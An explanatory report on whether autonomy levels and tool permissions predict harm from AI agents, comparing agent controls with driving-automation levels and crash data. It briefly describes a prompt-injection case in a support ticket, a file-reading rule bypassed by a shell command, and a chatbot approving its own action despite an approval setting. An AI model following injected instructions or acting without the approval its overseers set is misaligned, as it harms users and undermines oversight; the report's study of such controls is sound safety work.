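# Autonomy levels and tool permissions as predictors of risk from AI agents

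## What autonomy and permissions mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools and run in a loop, so that it takes actions as well as producing text. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer customers, search the web and make purchases. These actions can do damage, and people who build, buy or regulate agents want to predict which ones are likely to do a lot of it. One common approach is to grade an agent by its autonomy, meaning how far it acts without a person's involvement. Another is to look at its permissions, meaning which data, tools, money and accounts it can reach, and whether anyone can undo what it does with them. Autonomy and permissions often rise together, which is probably why people confuse them, but an agent can have a lot of one and almost none of the other.

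In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition of an agent. They quote OpenAI defining agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a model directs its own processes and use of tools. If independence is part of the definition, an agent with low autonomy is nearly a contradiction. Defining an agent as a model that uses tools in a loop allows autonomy to vary, which is necessary for comparing autonomy levels with tool permissions.

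### How a coding agent works

A developer at an online shop might ask a coding agent to find out why the order page is slow, and give it a connection to the company's customer database. The agent's model produces only text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request to run a command or a database query. A tool is any function the agent can call in this way. The program around the model, called the harness, checks the request against its rules, runs it, and adds the output to the model's next input.

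In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes how Codex, the company's coding agent, repeats this cycle until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin course slides from 2026, explains that nothing on disk changes until the harness runs a tool, contrary to the common belief that the model executes things directly. A company can therefore put its controls between the model's request and its execution.

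An agent's permissions also depend on its credentials. A database uses a password or token to identify the account making a query, and applies that account's rights whether a person or a model wrote the query. Supabase, a company that hosts databases, offers a connector that lets an agent list tables, run queries and change the database's structure under the developer's own permissions. An agent asked only to speed up one page may therefore be able to delete every customer record, because the developer can.

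### Autonomy, capability and permission

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a design decision. The shop's developer could add an approval gate, which makes the agent wait for a person's permission before every query, or could let the agent work through the night alone. The database account has the same rights in both cases. The paper compares an agent that can only call a calculator but runs continuously with nobody watching to an agent that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy, even though it can do far less.

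Codex has separate settings for autonomy and permissions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the sandbox mode sets what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network, while the approval policy sets when it must stop and ask. A user can turn off approval prompts in any sandbox mode, including the one that only lets the agent read files.

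Capability here means how well an agent can carry out a task if nothing restricts it. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe an ExxonMobil agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. They rated it at the fourth of five capability levels but deployed it at the third of five levels of allowed autonomy, because unsupervised repairs can corrupt downstream data systems. Similarly, a capable employee may still need a signature before acting. However, the allowed autonomy level also includes reversibility, meaning whether anyone can undo an action's effects, at what cost and how quickly. At the third level, the agent can act without approval if someone can reverse the action.

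Papers use different terms for what this report calls permission. Feng and colleagues discuss it under "agency", as does *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which defines agency by the tools an agent has and the information it can access. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" for much the same thing.

### Enforced limits and stated limits

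A company can restrict an agent with enforced limits or stated limits. An enforced limit is a permission boundary that software applies whatever the agent tries. A stated limit exists only in the text given to the agent, which may not respect it. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code says that the software enforces permission rules, and that instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries but don't change what the software allows. Job descriptions are stated limits. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent told to act as a research analyst may still be able to construct a trading order and request its execution.

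Supabase's connector contains both kinds. In read-only mode it runs every query as a database user without write access, so a request to delete a table fails. It also wraps query results in text that discourages the model from following commands in the data, as a defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads. Supabase's example is a customer who files a support ticket telling the agent to copy a sensitive table into the reply. The company calls the added text "not foolproof" and advises people to review the output.

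Enforced limits can cover less than they appear to. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, from the same course, describes a rule that blocks Claude's file-reading tool from a folder of secret keys but doesn't stop a shell command from printing the same files. Blocking that command takes a boundary in the operating system. Even then, Bolin notes, the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself supplies, and outside connectors have to enforce their own limits. The shop's developer could therefore confine the agent to one folder with no internet access without restricting the database connector at all. The database account determines what the connector can do, so the software developer Willison recommends giving agents tightly scoped credentials. This applies the old security rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs.

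Some controls don't fit neatly into either category. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found that enforcement ranged from best-effort compliance by the agent, to a second AI model that judges each action, to fixed checks that use no AI. A second model is more than a stated limit because it applies whatever the agent tries, but its verdicts can vary and attackers can adapt to it.

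### A simple breakdown of expected harm

A small formula helps to show where each grade might matter. It is an illustration with invented figures, and nobody has fitted it to data:

expected harm = damaging actions attempted × share not stopped in time × loss per action after recovery

Autonomy mainly affects the middle factor, because a person at an approval gate can stop an action before it runs. Permissions determine which damaging actions are possible. A read-only account, for example, removes deletions from the count. Permissions also affect the loss, since destroying a disposable copy does less harm than destroying live data.

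Suppose the shop's agent makes one damaging attempt a week. Each unstopped attempt costs $100,000 after recovery if the agent is working on live data, but only $500 if it is working on a disposable copy, mostly for the time to make a new one.

| Data the agent can write to | Share the reviewer catches | Expected harm per week |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 80% | $20,000 |
| Live | No reviewer | $100,000 |
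| Disposable copy | No reviewer | $500 |
| Live | 99.9% | $100 |

Whether review or restricted permissions reduce harm more does not follow from the definitions. It depends on catch rates and losses that somebody has to measure. Removing the reviewer who catches 80% of damaging attempts multiplies the harm by five, while moving the unreviewed agent to a copy divides it by 200. But a reviewer who catches more than 99.5% of damaging attempts reduces harm more than the copy does, as the last row shows for a catch rate of 99.9%.

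Published frameworks break risk into similar parts. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, an information security standard, derives risk from how often a threat acts, the probability that the act causes a loss, and the size of the loss. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) is a closer match. It defines expected loss as P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H], where P(F) is the probability of a failure, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm.

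In their formula, automation changes only the middle term because they explicitly assume that the failure rate does not depend on the level of automation. That rate could fall with automation if firms test highly automated systems harder, or rise if such systems handle more decisions and so meet more unusual cases.

Srivastava and Sah's one real case also shows how putting numbers into formulas like this can mislead. In 2012, faulty trading software lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. They set automation at about 0.9, use the same 0.9 as the probability that failure becomes harm, assume a maximum exposure of $500 million, and solve for the probability of failure, which comes out at about 0.98. But $440 million is the loss from a failure that had already happened, so the same arithmetic would give near-certainty even for a one-in-a-thousand accident.

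The factors also interact. A reviewer facing hundreds of prompts a day is unlikely to keep catching 80% of the bad ones, and Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which users over-granted permissions when prompts overwhelmed them. Tighter permissions can improve review by leaving people fewer requests to read. OpenAI, for example, describes the Codex sandbox as a bounded place where routine work can proceed without confirmation. Autonomy can also raise the first factor, because an agent that works all night has more chances to do something destructive than one that waits for its user to return.

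The last factor in the formula has to be the average loss among the actions that nobody stopped, because the average across all attempts can be much lower. Suppose that over ten weeks nine attempts would cost $1,000 each and one would cost $991,000, for an average of $100,000. If a reviewer catches eight of the small ones, the catch rate is 80%, and using the average across all attempts gives an expected loss of $20,000 a week. The actual loss is $99,200 a week because the reviewer missed the large one.

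### What it means for a grade to predict risk

A grade predicts risk if agents with different grades have incidents at different rates, and if knowing the grade beforehand would have improved a forecast. The Open Group says that a risk measurement estimates a probability and a range of damage, but never predicts whether a particular event will happen. One spectacular failure by a highly autonomous agent is therefore weak evidence about whether autonomy predicts risk, and the test has to include many agents.

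Calculating incident rates requires exposure data, such as the number of agents or tasks run, or miles driven. If autonomous agents had 30 incidents in a million tasks and supervised agents had 10 in a hundred thousand, the autonomous agents would have more incidents but a lower rate, at 3 per 100,000 tasks compared with 10. Public incident counts are also filtered, in a process that *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes as a funnel. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and a database has to pick up the report and judge it in scope. Dramatic harms to vocal, English-speaking victims are more likely to be counted than others.

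Confounding is harder to deal with than missing counts. Suppose agents with write access have 6 incidents per 10,000 tasks and read-only agents have 1, regardless of autonomy. If 80% of autonomous agents' tasks involve write access, against 20% of supervised agents' tasks, the overall rates are 5 for autonomous agents and 2 for supervised ones. Autonomy appears to predict incidents but adds no information once permissions are known. Permissions could just as easily appear to predict incidents when the real difference is in autonomy. A fair test compares agents at different autonomy levels with the same permissions, then agents with different permissions at the same autonomy level, to measure how much each grade adds to predictions based on the other.

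Current records are poorly suited to testing whether autonomy and permissions predict risk. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records and found that autonomy labels varied with how each event came to light. Approval-gated agents appeared almost entirely through researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability disclosures, while fully autonomous agents appeared much more often through failures in the field. Information on tool privileges was too sparse to analyse. The labels can also mislead. In tests in May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and watched it approve the creation of an email draft by itself, so anyone coding that deployment from its settings would have overstated the human's role.

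Predicting how often incidents happen is also a different task from predicting how bad they are. In the shop, the agent on live data with an 80% reviewer causes a loss once every five weeks on average, while the unreviewed agent on the copy causes one every week. Judged by the number of incidents, the agent on the copy is five times worse, though it costs the shop a fortieth as much. Autonomy could be the better predictor of frequency and permissions the better predictor of severity, in which case it would be a mistake to ask which grade is better overall.

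A grade can also predict risk well but make a poor rule. Someone deciding whether to release an agent needs a quantity they can check beforehand and change if the result is unacceptable, and a regulator needs one that a company can't improve by relabelling its product. How often a reviewer actually catches an agent's harmful actions might be an excellent predictor, but it can be measured only after many attempts, some of them damaging. A company can confirm that a database account is read-only before the agent runs its first query, even if nobody has yet measured how much that setting lowers the incident rate across the industry.

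## Autonomy levels in driving and robotics, and the safety record behind them

Engineers were already grading machines by their independence in the 1970s. Driving is a good test of whether such grades predict harm, because the industry shares one set of levels and some companies publish the miles their vehicles drive, so researchers can calculate crash rates.

### From undersea robots to surgery

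Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) set out the best-known early scale. It reviewed ways to control underwater vehicles and robot arms from a distance, and its ten levels describe how an operator and a computer might divide a job such as taking a nut off a bolt. At level 1 the operator does everything. The computer lists options at level 2, recommends one at level 3, and picks one at level 4, but leaves the operator to carry it out. At level 5 the computer acts if the operator approves, which is an approval gate, and at level 6 it acts unless the operator stops it in time. Levels 7 to 10 mostly concern what the operator learns afterwards. The computer always reports what it did at level 7, reports only when asked at level 8, and decides whether to report at level 9. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

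This scale does not measure what damage the arm could cause. An arm loosening a nut on a scrapped pump and an arm loosening one on a live gas pipeline could both be at level 6.

A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the computer has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore graded four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A satnav, for example, gathers and analyses traffic data by itself and recommends a route, but does not steer the car. The three researchers wanted designers to ask first how each choice of level would affect the operator, for instance through workload or complacency. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action were secondary criteria. Even in this more careful scheme, designers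 had to assess the consequences of mistakes separately, because the level of automation did not measure them.

Experiments have not found that operators' performance changes steadily with the level of automation. In Endsley and Kaber's laboratory study, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people did worse when they and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that models based on levels of automation describe how people behave in complex real workplaces. Sheridan later said that readers had taken his ten levels more seriously than he expected.

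Later schemes for robots took different approaches to what the levels leave out. In the 2000s, a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems). It scores a robot on its independence from people, the complexity of its mission and the difficulty of its environment, so a robot that crosses a battlefield alone scores higher than one that crosses an empty warehouse alone. The mission and environment scores mainly measure how hard the job is, not how much damage a failure would do.

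Yang and colleagues proposed six autonomy levels for surgical robots in a 2017 editorial in *Science Robotics*. At level 0 the robot only follows the surgeon's movements. At level 1 it gives some mechanical guidance, and at level 2 it performs a task the surgeon has specified, such as a row of stitches. A level 3 robot proposes strategies for the surgeon to choose from, a level 4 robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and a level 5 robot needs no doctor. The scale closely resembles the driving levels. Both are based on who decides and who supervises, so a robot closing a skin incision and one stitching an artery could both be level 2.

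### How the driving levels work

The driving levels come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, published by SAE International, an association of engineers in the car, aerospace and commercial-vehicle industries. To assign a level, a manufacturer answers a few questions about what a feature does while it is switched on. Does it steer, control speed, or both? Does it also monitor the road and respond to what it detects? If something fails, does it bring the car to a safe stop by itself? Does it work only in certain conditions?

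| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Limited conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when asked | Yes |
| 4 | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | System | System | System | No |

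The person's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver has to watch the road constantly, even while the car steers and brakes. A Level 3 user can stop watching, but must be ready to drive when the system prompts them, and should also notice an obvious failure such as a burst tyre. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the prompt. At Level 4 nobody has to respond, because the car can pull over and stop by itself.

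The manufacturer intends these roles, and they don't change when people fail to perform them. If a Level 3 user falls asleep, SAE International still classes that person as ready to take over and the feature as Level 3. A Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises every mile. SAE International says that no set of tests could conclusively verify a feature's level, so manufacturers assign it from what they know of the design. The level is limited as a predictor of risk because it stays the same when the only person who could take over falls asleep, although a crash surely becomes more likely.

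SAE International also describes the levels as nominal, meaning the numbers name categories and don't rank them by merit or sophistication. It says the levels are descriptive and set no requirements. For example, a feature sold as Level 4 is really Level 3 if it sometimes relies on a remote person to take over, but SAE International says this doesn't mean the feature is unsafe.

### Why the operational design domain resembles a permission

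The last column of the table refers to the operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a feature is designed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The standard calls the domain "orthogonal" to the division of roles between person and system. Under the standard, an accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 has to give both.

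A vehicle's autonomy level does not show how hard its driving task is. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on tracks enclosed by barriers. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather has a much harder task, despite its lower level. Someone who knew only the levels would probably guess wrong about which vehicle was more likely to hit a pedestrian.

The domain, like a permission, restricts what can go wrong without changing how independently the system acts. A ban on freeways rules out high-speed freeway crashes. A speed cap reduces the harm from other crashes, since a car at 25 mph has a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 50 mph.

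Driving automation also has both enforced and stated limits. Level 3 and 4 features monitor whether they are within the conditions they were designed for, and prevent operation outside them. Level 1 and 2 features are not required to do this, so a driver can often switch on a highway system on a residential street, even if the owner's manual limits it to highways.

The analogy is imperfect because a driving system usually has to judge for itself whether the rain has become too heavy or the lane markings too faint, while a database rejects a forbidden query regardless of the agent's judgment. The domain also restricts the vehicle's surroundings more than its actions. A robotaxi inside its approved district can still turn, accelerate and hit someone, whereas an agent with a read-only account can't delete anything.

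### Crash evidence for Level 2

*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) tested whether cars with Level 2 systems have different crash rates from similar cars without them, as they should if handing more of the driving to the car predictably changes its safety. The study was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. It covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, using police-reported crashes in 17 states and mileage estimated from odometer readings.

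Cicchino compared cars with Level 2 systems to cars with only emergency features, such as automatic braking before a collision or a steering correction when the car drifts out of its lane. The analysis adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and gender, and included only crash types that Level 2 could plausibly prevent. In the table below, a ratio under 1 means the cars with Level 2 had fewer crashes per mile, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

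| Cars and crash type | Freeways and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the car in front | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Nissans with Level 2 had about a quarter fewer of these crashes on freeways than those without it. But their advantage was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system and its lane centring works only behind another car. Something else about the cars or their owners therefore probably explains much of the difference. Better headlights may be part of the explanation. IIHS (2024) explained that Rogues with the Level 2 system were more likely to have them, and the difference in lane-departure crashes was larger in the dark.

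The same study found that automatic emergency braking, with its collision warning, was associated with about half as many rear-end crashes on the Rogue. SAE International leaves emergency braking out of its levels because it acts only for a moment. A car with emergency braking and no other automation is therefore at Level 0, even though emergency braking had the clearest safety benefit in this study.

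This is weak evidence of a benefit, but it isn't good evidence that Level 2 does nothing. Cicchino knew which cars had the systems but not whether drivers had switched them on, and could not separate the mileage by road type. In an earlier trial of Volvo's system that Cicchino cites, drivers used it for only 8% to 20% of their freeway miles on average. If BMW drivers used theirs for 20% of equally risky miles, and it halved the crash rate while on, the overall ratio would be 0.90, almost exactly what the study found for BMW. Under the same assumptions about use and risk, the top of the BMW interval, 1.17, would fit a system that raised the crash rate by 85% while on, so the data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

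Newer and much larger data have not settled the question. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), from a partnership of carmakers and the US road safety regulator, linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports. Among 78,607 crashes in which a single vehicle left the road, cars with lane centring and related features were overrepresented in those with a driver aged 65 or older and in those on some wider roads. But PARTS did not directly measure whether the features prevent crashes, and it did not know whether they were switched on.

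### Crash evidence for Level 4

Most of the evidence on Level 4 comes from one company, Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automation above Level 1 under a rule called the Standing General Order. Waymo also voluntarily publishes the miles it drives with nobody in the driver's seat, so researchers can calculate its crash rates.

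Waymo's own researchers analysed 56.7 million of these miles, up to January 2025, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025). They compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, based on police-reported crashes in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes with injuries, airbag deployments and suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where its rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo's rate was not significantly higher for any of the 11 crash types.

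Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. About 3 crashes involved serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a reliable comparison.

The results of benchmarks like this depend on how the human crash rate is calculated. Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Both adjustments are reasonable, but a study that doesn't use them is also useful.

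For *Rise of the machines*, another IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% qualified, even counting the uncertain cases, because companies had to report even trivial contact. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 qualifying crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

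The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's adjusted benchmark is 6.71. The two studies also count Waymo's own injury crashes differently. Both find that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate, by 76% and 90%, but Waymo's exact percentages are less certain than their confidence intervals suggest.

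Empty cars account for some of Waymo's advantage in injuries, since 31 of its 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened with nobody inside. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. This is a fairly good reply, because empty seats can't easily explain the drop in airbag deployments.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo in San Francisco with Cruise, the other main Level 4 operator in the early data. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had more crashes per driverless mile, although each company had driven only about a million miles or fewer. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Services at the same level in the same city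 can therefore have quite different safety records.

Waymo's record shows that risk need not rise with the level of automation. Its Level 4 fleet has crashed less often than human drivers, whose cars are mostly at Levels 0 to 2. But this doesn't establish that a higher level makes a car safer, because Waymo's cars drove in a few cities with little snow, and these comparisons exclude freeways. The company also checks each new software release against its own safety criteria and compiles a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough, before it lets the cars drive alone. An operator that put a Level 4 system on unfamiliar roads without that work could have a much worse record.

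### Why federal crash reports can't compare Level 2 with Level 4

Report counts under the Standing General Order, which covers both Level 2 and Level 4, are a poor way to compare the safety of the two levels, mainly because the order does not require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its own mileage, but nobody publishes comparable figures for all privately owned cars with Level 2 systems, broken down by whether the system was on.

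Level 2 and Level 4 crashes are also counted differently. In its first years the order required companies to report even minor property damage for Level 4 vehicles, but only more serious crashes for Level 2, such as those in which an airbag deployed, a vehicle was towed or someone was taken to hospital. A robotaxi operator owns its cars and can check their sensor recordings after even a minor collision, whereas a carmaker may never hear about a crash in a customer's car unless the car transmits data or somebody complains. NHTSA changed the thresholds in June 2025, so even a single company's counts from before and after that date are hard to compare.

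Tow-aways are a weaker sign of a severe crash for robotaxis than for family cars, which limits the value of restricting the comparison to serious crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined 2,450 incidents involving Level 3 to 5 systems and found 791 in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, against 159 in which the other vehicle did. Robotaxis were usually the vehicles hit, often while stationary, so damage can't explain the gap. Operators send a tow truck whenever a car can't resume driving by itself, which can happen because of one broken sensor.

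Companies also label driverless cars differently in crash records. Waymo records the driver as "none", while Cruise recorded a remote operator. When Jang selected crashes from 2021 to 2024 recorded as having no driver of any kind, 455 of the 456 were Waymo's. An analyst could easily present results from that sample as findings about driverless cars in general.

The reports are still useful for questions that don't need mileage. For rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, Jang compared how often the automated car hit the vehicle in front with how often a vehicle behind hit it. The ratio was 0.12, or about one to eight, compared with one to one for human drivers. Without Waymo the ratio was 0.14, but the confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.45 because there were so few crashes. This suggests that automated cars are good at not running into things, but the ratio can't show how often they crash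 overall.

### Hazards that belong to particular levels

A defender of the levels could accept all of this and reply that they are meant to help locate hazards, not to give a total risk score. For example, if the system steers while a person watches, the person may stop watching. SAE International notes that monitoring the user is mainly useful at Levels 2 and 3. Studies have not found significant misuse at Level 1, where the driver still has to steer or control the speed, and at Level 4 the car doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

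The evidence for this hazard is better than the evidence on Level 2 crash rates. Cicchino cites several studies in which drivers looked away from the road more often and for longer, and did other things more often, when using these systems than when driving manually. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described the general problem in industrial plants forty years earlier. Automation can make the human part of the job harder, because the operator has to monitor a process that rarely goes wrong and take over when it does, with skills that have faded from lack of use.

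In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its test driver was looking at a phone, according to federal investigators. Under SAE International's rules, the car's system counted as Level 4 because Uber intended to build a Level 4 system. But the hazard was one associated with Level 2, because a person was supposed to be watching the road and wasn't. The levels can help engineers anticipate this kind of failure if they also look at who is actually supervising the car. The same problem arises when people supervise software agents.

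Removing the supervisor creates other hazards. A Level 4 car has to bring itself to a safe stop after something goes wrong, which often means pulling out of traffic. In 2023, the Cruise car was pulling out of traffic for this reason while the pedestrian was still underneath it.

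## The case for grading software agents by autonomy

The car industry agreed on one set of levels, but people who build and study software agents have not. They have proposed several scales, often borrowing from the driving levels, that don't all measure the same thing. But the scales rest on similar reasoning, which is that the less a person is involved in an agent's work, the more likely its mistakes are to do damage.

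### Five levels named for the user's role

Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role and illustrate each with the same example, in which a user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. At every level, the agent has the same model, tools and computer, and can browse the web, run code and write documents.

| Level | User's role | Who plans | Who acts | How the user can intervene |
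|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User | User, with the agent's help | Decide whether the agent acts at all |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Both | Edit the plan or take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | Agent, with feedback | Mostly the agent | Comment, pause, ask for changes |
| 4 | Approver | Agent | Agent | Approve or reject certain actions |
| 5 | Observer | Agent | Agent | Switch the agent off |

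At level 1, the user decides to read some studies and then look for data. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a study when asked, and completes lines of code while the user makes a chart. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user rewrites it, perhaps assigning the reading to the agent and keeping the data analysis. If the agent starts citing studies that don't exist, the user can take over the reading.

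At level 3, the user may have no way to take over. The agent does most of the work, but asks which topics to pursue and whether its sources are reliable. At level 4, it shows its plan without asking for feedback, and stops only if it gets stuck, needs a password, or reaches an action that requires approval. At level 5, it delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity log while the agent works, but the only control is an emergency off switch.

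### Autonomy as a design choice

These five versions of the agent differ only in the user's role, which illustrates Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design choice. Developers can set autonomy separately from capability, for example by letting a weak agent run alone on a simple job.

This is right as a claim about design, but their proposed measure of autonomy also depends on capability. In their "assisted evaluation", a tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. An agent that reaches a chosen success rate is at level 5. Otherwise the tester adds approvals, then consultation, and so on, and assigns the level at which the agent first reaches that rate.

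Suppose the required success rate is 90%, and the report-writing agent scores 80% alone and 92% with approvals. That puts it at level 4. If the developer switches to a model that scores 91% alone, the agent moves to level 5, even though the developer hasn't changed how it is meant to work with its user. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which is closer to capability than to design.

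Other researchers combine the two. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, propose levels that rise as agents gain memory, planning and tools. Level 1 includes simple question-and-answer bots, and level 5 is a hypothetical lifelong assistant. If incidents became more common at higher levels, it would be hard to tell whether less supervision, more tools or more ambitious tasks caused the increase. A scale based on the user's role is more likely to isolate the effect of autonomy, if people assign levels based on the agent's design rather than a test of its skill.

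### What other scales measure

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels to AI agents in general. An A.0 system acts only as its user dictates. An A.1 system can do a single task by itself, and an A.2 system can do a range of tasks, while the user stays ready to take control. An A.3 system can do most tasks independently but needs input on critical decisions. An A.4 system can do everything in certain circumstances, and an A.5 system can do everything without oversight.

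These definitions partly measure capability, because they refer to what a system "can perform" independently. They also depend on how much of the work the system covers. Feng and colleagues' unwatched calculator agent would be near the top of their own scale but seems to fit A.1.

A third approach is to read the agent's code. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. They scored the orchestration code, or harness, without running the agent. This is cheaper than testing the agent and avoids the risk of it doing something harmful during the test.

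Each application received a lower, middle or higher score on five attributes. Three concern oversight: whether interactions between agents follow a fixed sequence, how often the agents consult a person, and how easily someone can see what they are doing. Some scores come almost directly from a setting. For example, AutoGen lets a developer choose whether an agent asks for human input always, only when it is about to finish, or never. The other two attributes, the actions an agent can take and the environment it can reach, are really permissions.

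Three researchers scored ten applications. Seven of the applications never consulted the user, and eight could run arbitrary code. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was fairly good about human involvement (0.65), fairly low about how visible the agents' work was to users (0.47), and poor about actions (0.30), partly because developers can add custom tools that are hard to assess from the code. With only ten applications, this is modest evidence that autonomy is easier to grade consistently than permissions, at least by this method.

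Code can also give a false picture of oversight. An AutoGen agent set to "always" ask for input may continue without it after a delay if its developer has also set an automatic reply. An application can consult the user through one agent while several others work unsupervised. Feng and colleagues object that code inspection misses how people and agents interact in practice. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suggest that the answer may depend on which actions are being approved.

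The three scales can give the same agent very different grades. The report-writing agent might be able to do the whole job alone, but its developer might leave the planning to the user, require approval for every action, and let approved code run directly on the user's computer with internet access. That agent would be at level 1 on Feng and colleagues' scale. It could be as high as A.4 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, based on what it can do. On Cihon and colleagues' scale, it would get the lowest score for human involvement and the highest for actions and environment. A claim that "autonomy predicts incidents" could therefore be true on one scale and false on another.

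### Why less supervision could mean more harm

Each time a person reviews an agent's work, they have a chance to catch a mistake. If a user catches half of all errors at each of three independent reviews, only an eighth get through. In practice, reviews are less independent, because someone who misses an error once may well miss it again. Reviewers also have to examine the work before approving it. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to proceed carries similar risks to one that needs none.

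Mistakes can also accumulate over a long run. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, its chance of finishing *n* steps without an error is *pⁿ*. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) covers 2,518 agent runs of up to 200 steps, with an average of 33 steps on one benchmark of command-line tasks. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step would have a 72% chance of completing 33 steps without an error and a 13% chance of completing 200.

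The formula is too simple, because agents sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, also cites evidence that failures cluster at particular stages of a run. But some errors do more damage than the formula suggests, because later steps depend on them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an agent can keep reusing a wrong ID or a badly filtered table as if it were correct, and produce work that is consistent but wrong. If the report-writing agent downloads the wrong employment figures, its charts could all agree with one another and still be useless.

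Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Anthropic's Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems and trace each failure to the original error. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all the failures, no agent acted on it.

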